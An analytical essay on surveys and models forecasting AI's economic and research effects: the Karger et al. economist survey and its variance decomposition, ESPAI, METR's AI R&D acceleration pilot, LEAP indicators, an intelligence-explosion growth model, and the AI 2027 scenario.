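The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave the rapid scenario an average chance of 14%. The median economist expected the US economy to grow 3.5% a year in the late 2040s after rapid progress, compared with 2.5% in an unconditional forecast. One extra percentage point is a modest effect for AI that outperforms people at most mental and physical work. The small difference also largely determines what the survey can show about why forecasters disagree.

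### An eight-hour survey

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 of them, about 3%, finished the survey. After the team removed people who didn't meet its criteria, 69 economists and 52 AI experts remained. Superforecasters and members of the public also took part. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour for up to ten hours. The team also offered prizes for the best written explanations rather than for accuracy.

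Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates, although Karger and colleagues call the group "leading" in a summary. Another 43 work on growth and technology, and 24 work on AI. The 69 were less experienced than the economists on the invitation lists (26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57%) and more likely to live in Europe.

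To correct for this, the team gave more weight to experienced economists and to those in North America. That lowered the median forecast of growth in the late 2040s after rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. It also lowered forecasts of labor force participation, the share of people aged 16 or over who have a job or are looking for one. For 2050, the unconditional forecast fell from 60% to 58.3% and the forecast for rapid progress fell from 58% to 55%, so the apparent effect of rapid AI progress grew from 2 percentage points to 3.3. These shifts are large compared with the differences between scenarios, though the team points out that they are small compared with the economists' own uncertainty.

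The team also checked whether each person's answers were consistent. For example, an unconditional forecast should lie between the person's lowest and highest conditional forecasts. Other checks flagged growth forecasts outside −2% to 30%, and anyone who disagreed with more than 85% of participants about the direction of AI's effect. The team invited experts and superforecasters to review their flagged answers but told them they could keep any that reflected their real views. It excluded answers only for failing the consistency check. The whole process lowered economists' median forecast of growth to 2030 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3% and left the unconditional forecast at 2.5%.

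### Growth, work and wealth

The table gives the median economist's forecasts. The growth figures are yearly averages over five years.

| Outcome | Recent figure | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation, start of 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
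| Labor force participation, start of 2050 | 62.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 55.5% | 50% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households, 2050 | 71.2% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61% but still expected growth close to its recent rate, because they expected even moderate progress to add very little to growth by 2030. Weighting the three conditional medians by the average probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or 2.5%, the same as the unconditional forecast.

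That figure is optimistic compared with other forecasts. Karger and colleagues compare it with nine official and private forecasts for the same years. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and only the White House budget office's is higher, at 2.8%. The two forecasts that extend to the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%.

An economy growing 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. US growth was faster still from 1951 to 1973, averaging about 4.1% a year. The richest tenth last held 80% of US wealth in 1939, and labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

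Labor force participation would fall even without AI as the population ages. From 62% in February 2026, it falls by 2.8 points in the slow scenario and 7 points in the rapid one. The paper attributes the 4.2-point difference to AI. This is about 11 million of the 270 million people in the relevant population, rounded in the paper to 10 million jobs. The slow scenario also includes useful AI, so it isn't a true baseline, and according to the paper, the difference does not cleanly measure AI's effect. Unemployment hardly changes in these forecasts because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

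Under rapid progress, AI experts expected much more growth than economists did, with a median forecast of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s. The middle half of their forecasts ranged from 3.1% to 10%. Superforecasters gave 4.0% and the public 4.5%. But AI experts expected a slightly lower median household income in 2050 than economists did ($95,000 rather than $100,000). They also expected workers to receive a smaller share of output (40% rather than 45%), with more going to owners of capital.

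The medians also don't show how unsure the economists were. Assuming rapid progress, their typical 80% interval was 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s and 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050. Pooling all the economists' distributions gives a roughly one in seven chance of participation below 45%.

Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labor force participation in 2030 by 2 percentage points if AI progress was rapid, more than any of the other five policies in the survey, but only 14% supported it. Retraining for displaced workers had 72% support, although economists expected it to raise participation by only 1 point. The public made similar economic forecasts, but 57% of them supported the job guarantee.

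### The reasons respondents gave

Economists who expected modest growth most often cited how slowly earlier technologies, such as electricity, had raised productivity. One economist pointed out that firms adopting AI must first retrain staff and redesign their work, and that official statistics don't count much of this as investment. Measured productivity is then too low in the early years and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

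Others doubted that the physical economy could keep up, because power plants, chip factories and data centers take years to build. Many expected ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of the gain. One economist noted that many uses of ChatGPT involve no sale and so add nothing to measured output, and that cheaper medical diagnoses could even reduce it. The same economist added that if the gains went mainly to a few rich owners, weak demand from everyone else could also limit growth.

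The people with the highest growth forecasts put more weight on science, expecting AI to speed up research enough for the gains to outweigh any drag from demographics or politics.

Forecasts of labor force participation depended on whether new jobs would replace lost ones. Some respondents thought workers would give up looking for work once their skills became obsolete, while others imagined a society rich enough for people to choose leisure. A few expected participation to rise because AI would extend lives so much that people couldn't afford to retire.

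Some individual answers were far more extreme than the medians. One economist put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more and so entered −100% as the 10th percentile for growth and 20% for the best case. A superforecaster thought humanity had a 40% chance of extinction if anyone developed AGI.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, because by then firms would have had almost two decades to adopt the AI of the rapid scenario. For the later period, several respondents argued that the largest gains would come during adoption and might be over by 2045. If they are right, growth could be very fast in the 2030s and then slow down. The survey would miss this because it has no question about growth between 2030 and 2044. Karger and colleagues estimate that the economy of 2050 would be 25% larger on the rapid path than on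 the unconditional one, but to get this figure they drew a straight line between the growth rates in the two periods they asked about.

### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ widely. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's review of models in which growth keeps accelerating once AI can automate both production and research.

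The economist Tom Cunningham argued in *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth* (2025) that such forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI's capabilities will improve, and less about AI's present economic effect, how quickly firms will adopt it or how well its output can replace human work. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he writes, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Acemoglu's estimate and the accelerating models fit this account fairly well, because they assume very different AI.

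If Cunningham is right, two economists who imagine the same AI should give similar growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues could test this because they asked each person how likely the rapid scenario was and how much growth to expect if it happened. They conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

### Splitting the variance into four parts

Their test uses variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Imagine picking one of the economists at random, then picking a scenario according to that economist's probabilities, and finally drawing a growth rate from his or her forecast for that scenario. Repeating this many times gives a wide spread of growth rates, for four reasons:

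- **Uncertainty within scenarios:** each economist is unsure about growth even when the scenario is known.
- **Disagreement within scenarios:** economists expect different growth in the same scenario.
- **Uncertainty between scenarios:** each economist is unsure which scenario will happen, and the scenarios have different average growth.
- **Disagreement between scenarios:** economists give the rapid scenario different probabilities.

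Cunningham's view predicts a large share for disagreement between scenarios, and the authors' view a large share for disagreement within them.

Let *Y* be growth, *I* the forecaster, and *R* the scenario, which is 1 for rapid and 0 for slow or moderate. *E* stands for an average and *V* for a variance. Writing *m_R* for the average growth that forecasters expect in scenario *R*, the total variance is

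V[Y] = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(m_R | I)] + V(E[m_R | I]).

The terms are in the same order as the list. The last two can be written more simply using *d*, the difference in average growth between the rapid scenario and the rest, and *p*, a forecaster's probability of the rapid scenario. Uncertainty between scenarios is *d*² times the average of *p*(1 − *p*), and disagreement between scenarios is *d*² times the variance of *p*.

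Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters who count equally:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.0%, give or take 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 6.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.4%, give or take 0.6 |

The "give or take" figures are standard deviations, the square roots of variances. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. Forecaster A gives it four times B's probability and so counts four times as much in that scenario, where average growth is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6, or 7.6%. The same method gives 2.24% for the other scenarios, so *d* is 5.36 and *d*² is about 28.7. The four parts are:

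| Part | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within scenarios | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 8% |
| Disagreement within scenarios | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 | 0.19 | 3% |
| Uncertainty between scenarios | 28.7 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 2 | 4.74 | 78% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | 28.7 × 0.15² | 0.65 | 11% |

In the second row, 0.64 and 0.038 are the variances of the two forecasters' expected growth within each scenario. In the last row, 0.15 is how far each forecaster's probability lies from the average of 25%. Cunningham would be right about this pair, since their disagreement about AI contributes over three times as much variance as their disagreement about its effects.

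The real economists were very different:

| Outcome | Uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Uncertainty between scenarios | Disagreement between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Growth, late 2040s | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

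For growth to 2030, economists' disagreement within scenarios is about 50 times as large as their disagreement between scenarios. AI experts show the same pattern, with the two accounting for 14.3% and 0.5% of the variance. But most of the variance comes from the typical economist being very unsure about growth under any scenario, rather than from disagreement among economists.

### Why the scenarios account for so little

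The two between-scenario parts make up a small share of the variance because economists expected the rapid scenario to add only about one percentage point of growth. Together, they equal the square of that difference (*d*²) times the average probability of rapid progress times the average probability of the alternative, or roughly 1² × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.12. That is only about 5% of the total variance of 2.23.

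Greater disagreement about AI progress couldn't have made the disagreement between scenarios as large as the disagreement within them. Suppose 14% of the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the other 86% certain it wouldn't happen. If rapid progress still added one percentage point to growth, disagreement between scenarios would have been only about 5% of the variance, a third of the disagreement within scenarios. With the probabilities the economists actually gave, rapid progress would have had to add about seven points for the two to be equal.

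The quartiles of the forecasts show the same thing without a variance calculation. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises an unconditional growth forecast by only 0.13 points. But the middle half of the unconditional forecasts for 2030 spanned a full point, from 2% to 3%.

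So the survey's result partly restates the economists' modest forecasts. It is still informative, because how much growth AI would add is an economic question, and the survey could have produced a different answer. But it shows that disagreement about AI does little to change the forecasts of people who expect AI to add little growth. People who expect explosive growth from advanced AI have much more reason to care how soon it arrives.

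A simpler comparison in Karger and colleagues also supports their conclusion. They first divided the economists by whether their probability of rapid progress was above the median. The more optimistic group's median unconditional forecast of growth to 2030 was 2.6%, compared with 2.2% for the others. The two groups expected almost the same growth if rapid progress did happen, 3.3% and 3.5%. Dividing the economists by how much growth they expected from rapid progress made a much larger difference. Those who expected at least 5% a year by 2030 gave a median unconditional forecast of 53.3% for participation in 2050, while the rest gave 60%, though the first group had only 15 people. LEAP's economists provide another check, since they gave rapid progress twice the probability and still had a median growth forecast of 2.5% for 2030.

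### How much disagreement about AI the method misses

Karger and colleagues worry most that economists who assume rapid progress may picture different mixes of software and robots. The method counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Economists may also differ in how far they expect AI to exceed the rapid description, from barely meeting it to going far beyond it. The researchers think the effect was limited, because respondents who departed from the text mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

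A more serious problem is that the first growth question ends at the start of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year. Nearly all the growth the question covers would therefore happen before the AI in the rapid scenario existed, which helps explain why the growth forecasts differ so little between scenarios.

Growth forecasts for the late 2040s depend on what happens to AI after 2030, which the scenarios don't specify. One economist wrote that AI would reach the rapid level by 2050 in every scenario. Another saw a substantial chance of an AI takeoff between 2030 and 2050 whatever had happened by 2030, and so forecast high growth in all three. A sceptic who expects AI to stall in the 2030s would disagree with both of them about AI, as Cunningham claims, but the method would count this as disagreement within scenarios and therefore about economics. Some of the 19.4% for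 growth in the late 2040s must be disagreement about AI, but the survey can't show how much.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. They had to be combined because the survey collected 10th and 90th percentiles only for the unconditional and rapid forecasts, and the rest were worked out from those. Economists differed most about the slow scenario, with the middle half giving it a probability between 17% and 60%. The effect on growth to 2030 is probably minor. Median growth in the two scenarios differs by only 0.6 points, so separating them would reclassify perhaps one or two of the 16.1 percentage points.

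Working out the slow and moderate forecast in this way also meant dropping some answers. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens, but is almost certain that growth will be close to 4% overall. No forecast for the other scenarios can make those answers consistent. The paper's text puts the share of economists' forecasts dropped for this reason at 11% to 21%, depending on the question, while its appendix lists about 6% to 16%. For growth to 2030, the appendix lists 7% for economists and 22% for AI experts. Answers are most likely to be inconsistent when someone thinks rapid progress is likely and expects it to change growth a lot, so dropping them probably made the scenarios look less important than respondents thought.

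Historical charts may have had a similar effect. The survey displayed past growth prominently next to the forecast boxes, and the authors accept that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it. The authors also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the distributions, although some experts forecast much higher growth.

They also acknowledge that the survey may have missed the people with the most extreme views about AI. Including them would not necessarily have supported Cunningham. Suppose 90 economists give rapid progress a 10% chance and expect it to raise growth from 2.5% to 3.5%, while ten technologists give it a 60% chance and expect 20% growth. The two groups disagree about both AI and economics, but disagreement within scenarios is still more than seven times as large as disagreement between them. If the economists also expected 20% growth from rapid progress, all the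 disagreement would be about AI. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would have to describe the AI that the technologists have in mind, including what it can do after 2030, and ask economists how fast the economy would grow with it.

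## Asking forecasters about a sudden acceleration of AI progress

Forecasts of explosive economic growth usually assume that AI will speed up its own development. Survey researchers have asked about this in three ways. ESPAI's organisers show respondents an argument for such a speed-up and ask whether it is right. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute set a numerical threshold and asked how likely it was that AI progress would exceed it. LEAP's organisers asked about test scores, hiring and company valuations, which a speed-up might affect.

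### An argument to accept or reject

ESPAI respondents imagine that HLMI exists and then read an argument that "some people" have made. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make that progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents say how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct". Grace and colleagues found that the median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was "even chance", which covers 41% to 60%.

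The argument covers only what happens if AI does nearly all research, and even then the loop only "could" make technological progress ten times faster, so this result is not a 50% forecast of a fast takeoff. A respondent who thinks a tenfold speed-up is possible but unlikely might still call the argument correct. Another might expect AI to improve explosively but reject the argument because "technological progress" includes drugs that need clinical trials and machines that need factories.

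The survey's other questions on the subject are closer to ordinary forecasts. They give these median probabilities, all of which assume that HLMI has arrived:

| Outcome | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans in all professions | 10% | 60% |

Only the 60% has changed since 2016, when it was 50%.

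The median answers give a 20% chance of a speed-up within two years, or about 11% a year. The rise from 20% to 80% over the next 28 years implies only about 5% a year, provided the speed-up hasn't already happened. A speed-up is therefore about twice as likely in each of the first two years as in a later one. At these rates, the chance within five years is about 31%, lower than the even chance that respondents gave the argument. The word "could" may explain the difference. The distinction between feasibility and adoption may also explain it, since HLMI requires only that machines can do all the research, while the argument applies only if they actually do it.

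Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect such a feedback loop, which they call an "intelligence explosion", but thought it a substantial possibility. That is a fair reading, but nobody could score these answers for accuracy, because the questions don't define a measure of technological progress and the two-year and thirty-year periods start only when HLMI arrives.

### When a feedback loop speeds up

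The most doubtful step in the argument is from the claim that AI progress would speed up to the claim that it would become ten times faster. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of when progress would slow down, which assumes that AI does all AI research and ignores limits on computing power and data.

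Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A higher *β* means improvements become harder to find as software gets better. A lower *λ* means extra researchers add less, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if *r*, the ratio λ/β, is above 1, and slows if below 1.

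Averaging earlier estimates for three areas of AI research gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software is making AI training more efficient. The next three doublings take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and after nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. But if *λ* were 0.8 and *β* were 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

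The data don't show which case is right. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for *r* extends below 1. The estimates also come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, so hardware may explain some of the gains attributed to their work, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. If the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down as they approach that limit, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. A single training run can already take three months or more.

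### A threshold in effective compute

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced "technological progress" with a quantity called effective compute. The growth in effective compute from an older AI model to a newer one is the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match the newer model's performance using only the algorithms available when the older one was made. This assumes they had about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. For example, if the newer model uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

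Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

Suppose that effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, or a millionfold in total. A threefold acceleration would fit the same growth into two years, which means growing a thousandfold each year, or tenfold every four months. Growing 30-fold a year would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because two years of it would give 900-fold growth, which would have taken almost three years at the old pace.

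The threshold depends heavily on the assumed past rate:

| Assumed yearly growth, 2018–2024 | Growth over six years | Yearly growth needed for two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15,625 times | 125 times |
| 10 times | 1 million times | 1,000 times |
| 20 times | 64 million times | 8,000 times |

Doubling the estimate of past yearly growth makes the required yearly growth eight times as large. Two participants who disagreed about past growth could therefore give different probabilities even if they expected the same future growth.

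Most of the acceleration would probably have to come from algorithms. Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate significantly, and that rapid acceleration was most likely in post-training enhancements, the improvements developers make to a model after its main training run. Suppose the tenfold yearly growth combined a fourfold increase in computing power with a 2.5-fold gain from algorithms. Making overall progress three times as fast would mean thousandfold growth each year. If computing power still grew fourfold, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 250, which would take about six years at the old rate. Algorithmic progress would therefore have to become about six times as fast.

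The deadline is tight too. The last two-year period that counts starts at the beginning of 2027. If effective compute grew at the old rate of tenfold a year in 2027, it would have to grow 100,000-fold in 2028 to reach the threshold. Forecasters who were sure that AI progress would triple in speed in 2029 could give this question a probability close to zero without contradicting themselves.

Even with all these numbers, the answer would depend on expert judgment. Researchers used to compare models by how well they predicted text, but that measure misses later gains, such as those from training models to reason, and no single benchmark works for models of very different ability. METR therefore imagined a panel of experts that would use benchmarks and other evidence to compare the models' economic value. Experts who agreed on every test score might still disagree about how much an older model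 would have needed to be scaled up. METR also saw signs in participants' written reasons that some had understood the concepts differently.

### The superforecasters changed their minds

The pilot's main median forecasts were:

| Forecast | 8 experts | 10 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
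| Each of four extreme societal events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

When forecasters assumed that AI could outperform researchers on month-long projects, the gap between the groups narrowed from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. METR concludes that seeing whether AI reaches this level would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

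The superforecasters also seem to have doubted that AI would reach the milestone in time. Suppose one of them held both of the group's median views. Her 8% must be at least 18% times her probability that AI reaches the milestone, so that probability can be at most 8/18, or 44%.

The experts' figures are harder to interpret, because the experts may have expected AI to reach the milestone anyway, or may have thought the milestone had little to do with acceleration. If they expected AI to reach it, they thought that even with AI outperforming researchers on month-long projects, there was about an 80% chance that it would not triple the speed of progress by the deadline.

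Participants learned little from a different condition, in which AI outperformed people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Many already expected this by 2027. If someone thinks a milestone is 90% likely, assuming it happens can raise their 20% forecast for another event to at most about 22% (20 ÷ 0.9). One participant expected developers to train their models towards the test, even if unintentionally, without giving them broader skills. Another thought the benchmark did not test novelty and open-ended planning.

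The groups disagreed more when they assumed an expert panel had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The assumption is closer to ESPAI's premise that AI does nearly all research. METR's conclusion therefore applies to month-long projects but not to the full automation of research, where the groups still disagreed about whether the feedback loop would work.

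With so few people, one person can noticeably change a median. If the eight experts had answered 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the median would have been 20%, halfway between the middle two answers. If the person who said 15% had instead said 30%, the median would have been 27.5%. The experts' actual shift of half a point is therefore no evidence that they changed their minds, and even the superforecasters' ten-point rise could be due in large part to a few people. METR calls some of its medians fragile because answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

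The experts METR invited had technical research experience in AI or experience in forecasting its progress. One of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three others had done machine-learning research. METR says they don't represent AI experts in general and treats the results as only suggestive.

### Why the gap on extreme events remained

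METR chose the extreme events as signs of very rapid growth or instability. They included world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and a disaster on the scale of COVID. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration in AI progress, but this didn't close the gap between them. For example, tripling both groups' estimates would have raised one from 18% to 54% and the other from 0.4% to only 1.2%.

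In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The experts also expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters doubted that it would do so or cause a COVID-scale disaster, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene.

The second disagreement matters more, as an invented example shows. Suppose an expert thinks a threefold acceleration is 90% likely to mean AGI, and that AGI has a 50% chance of causing an extreme event. The expert then puts the chance of the event by this route at 45%. A superforecaster who answers the same two questions with 50% and 1% gets 0.5%. If the expert convinced her that the acceleration certainly meant AGI, her answer would rise only to 1%. Karger and colleagues found something similar among economists, who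 differed more about the effects of capable AI than about how likely it was.

World energy use is easier to measure than "transformation", but may be a poor proxy for it. Doubling energy use in a year would require as much extra energy as the world now uses, even if AI had already taken over most office work. A superforecaster could expect AI to change society profoundly and still give energy use almost no chance of doubling that fast.

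The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's Wave 9, both superforecasters and experts thought a major harm event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050, though that event was much less extreme than those in the pilot. The superforecasters also weren't always more cautious than the experts about AI's abilities. In spring 2026, according to the institute, their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

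### Indirect signs in LEAP

LEAP's organisers devoted Wave 4, in November and December 2025, to the same feedback loop. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of possible signs of this loop, but not of how likely an acceleration is.

| Indicator | Starting point | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on a set of hard programming problems | One of 15 solved by each of the top models | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
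| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with at most a year's experience | 7% | 7.8% in 2040 |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million in 2030, $32 million in 2040 |
| Three companies worth at least $10 billion each with five or fewer staff | None given | 50% chance by the end of 2032 |
| Capacity of very large data centers | 36 gigawatts in 2024 | 92 gigawatts in 2030 |

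The median forecasts don't include a takeoff. Company value per employee rises by about 7% a year to 2030 and 5% a year in the following decade, and data center capacity grows by about 17% a year. But the experts may still have thought a takeoff possible. Suppose a panelist gives a takeoff by 2030 a 20% chance and expects it to push company values far above any other outcome. Her median and 75th percentile would both describe a world without a takeoff, because the takeoff takes up only the top 20% of her probability. Panelists usually gave no percentile above the 75th, so their forecasts of quantities could easily leave out a takeoff they considered possible.

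The indicators could also change for other reasons. Some panelists thought high valuations and data center construction were signs of a bubble. Some blamed the lack of junior hiring on the wider economy, and others blamed it on AI. A takeoff might not show up in data center construction at first, since the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe can run on existing hardware.

The programming test is more directly related to AI research. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on it, the level the median expert had expected by the end of 2030. However, a commenter on the institute's post noted that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The result is good evidence that the median expert underestimated AI's programming ability, but weak evidence about how fast AI research would go if AI did it.

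### Larger studies and better measures

METR wanted to better understand the disagreement about extreme events before expanding the pilot. The larger studies published since then cover different questions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power.

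These interviews add reasons that the pilot was too small to collect, but they can't replace the pilot's probability estimates. Field and colleagues recruited many participants through papers and workshops on subjects such as self-improving AI, and others through personal contacts, so their sample probably included more people who took the idea seriously than a random sample would have.

One interviewee, a forecasting researcher, said of regulatory limits on AI that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. Survey questions have the same problem. The argument in ESPAI stays close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but answers about it can't be scored. Counting the employees of a $10 billion company is easy but provides little evidence about a takeoff.

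Chan and colleagues also call a precise definition of an intelligence explosion "tricky" and leave it to future work. They suggest data that companies could report, including the share of research contributions made by AI and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Anthropic already reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Forecasters could predict the next figure and learn within months whether they were right. They would also need the efficiency data, because AI could do most of a company's research without speeding up progress.

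## AI 2027 and the forecasting model behind it

LEAP's three scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 but not how it gets there. A few authors can instead write a story that dates every step, and the best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to AI that surpasses all humans at all tasks during 2027. A quantitative model of when AI would automate coding supported the dates. The group later built a larger model, the AI Futures Model.

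### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content of AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander made it more readable. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. After finishing the first ending, they added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

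AI 2027 bases its forecast for 2025 and 2026 mostly on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. The forecast is much less certain for 2027, when AI in the story starts to speed up AI research noticeably. The pace of that year is roughly a median guess, and the forecast allows for progress up to about five times slower or faster. At those extremes, the events of 2027 would take five years or about ten weeks.

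Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that AI 2027's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By the time they published, 2027 was their most likely year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for the story's key milestone, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, was 2030, three years later than in the story.

### How each AI system speeds up the next

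AI 2027 uses a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems very fast, but fails at simple long tasks | 1.5 |
| By January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | The same work, after further training | 2 |
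| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Designs and runs experiments almost as well as top human experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does any coding task better than the best engineers, faster and more cheaply | 4 |

AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power. The multiplier applies only to the algorithmic half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast, and a multiplier of 4 makes it 2.5 times as fast.

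In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 with Agent-1's help. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then work as researchers and produce training data, which leads to two breakthroughs. One lets a model reason without writing its thoughts down as text. The other is a way to train a model to quickly produce results that it previously needed far more computing power to reach. Agent-3 uses both. Once Agent-3 has automated coding, OpenBrain can quickly build training exercises for the skills the model still lacks, such as research taste, the ability to judge what to study and which experiments to run.

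AI 2027 assumes strongly diminishing returns to coding labor. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times their normal speed. That is as much labor as 1.5 million coders, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as without AI, because coding is just one part of research.

The story also covers politics. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and the US president responds with cyberattacks on China's leading AI company.

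### The dispute over the first timeline model

AI 2027 based the March 2027 date largely on METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of coding task that AI could handle. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months since then. AI 2027 projected that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years. The forecast then adjusted for the difference between METR's tasks and real work.

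In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One response, *The practical value of flawed models*, describes much of the critique as an attack on the model's "superexponential" growth curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last.

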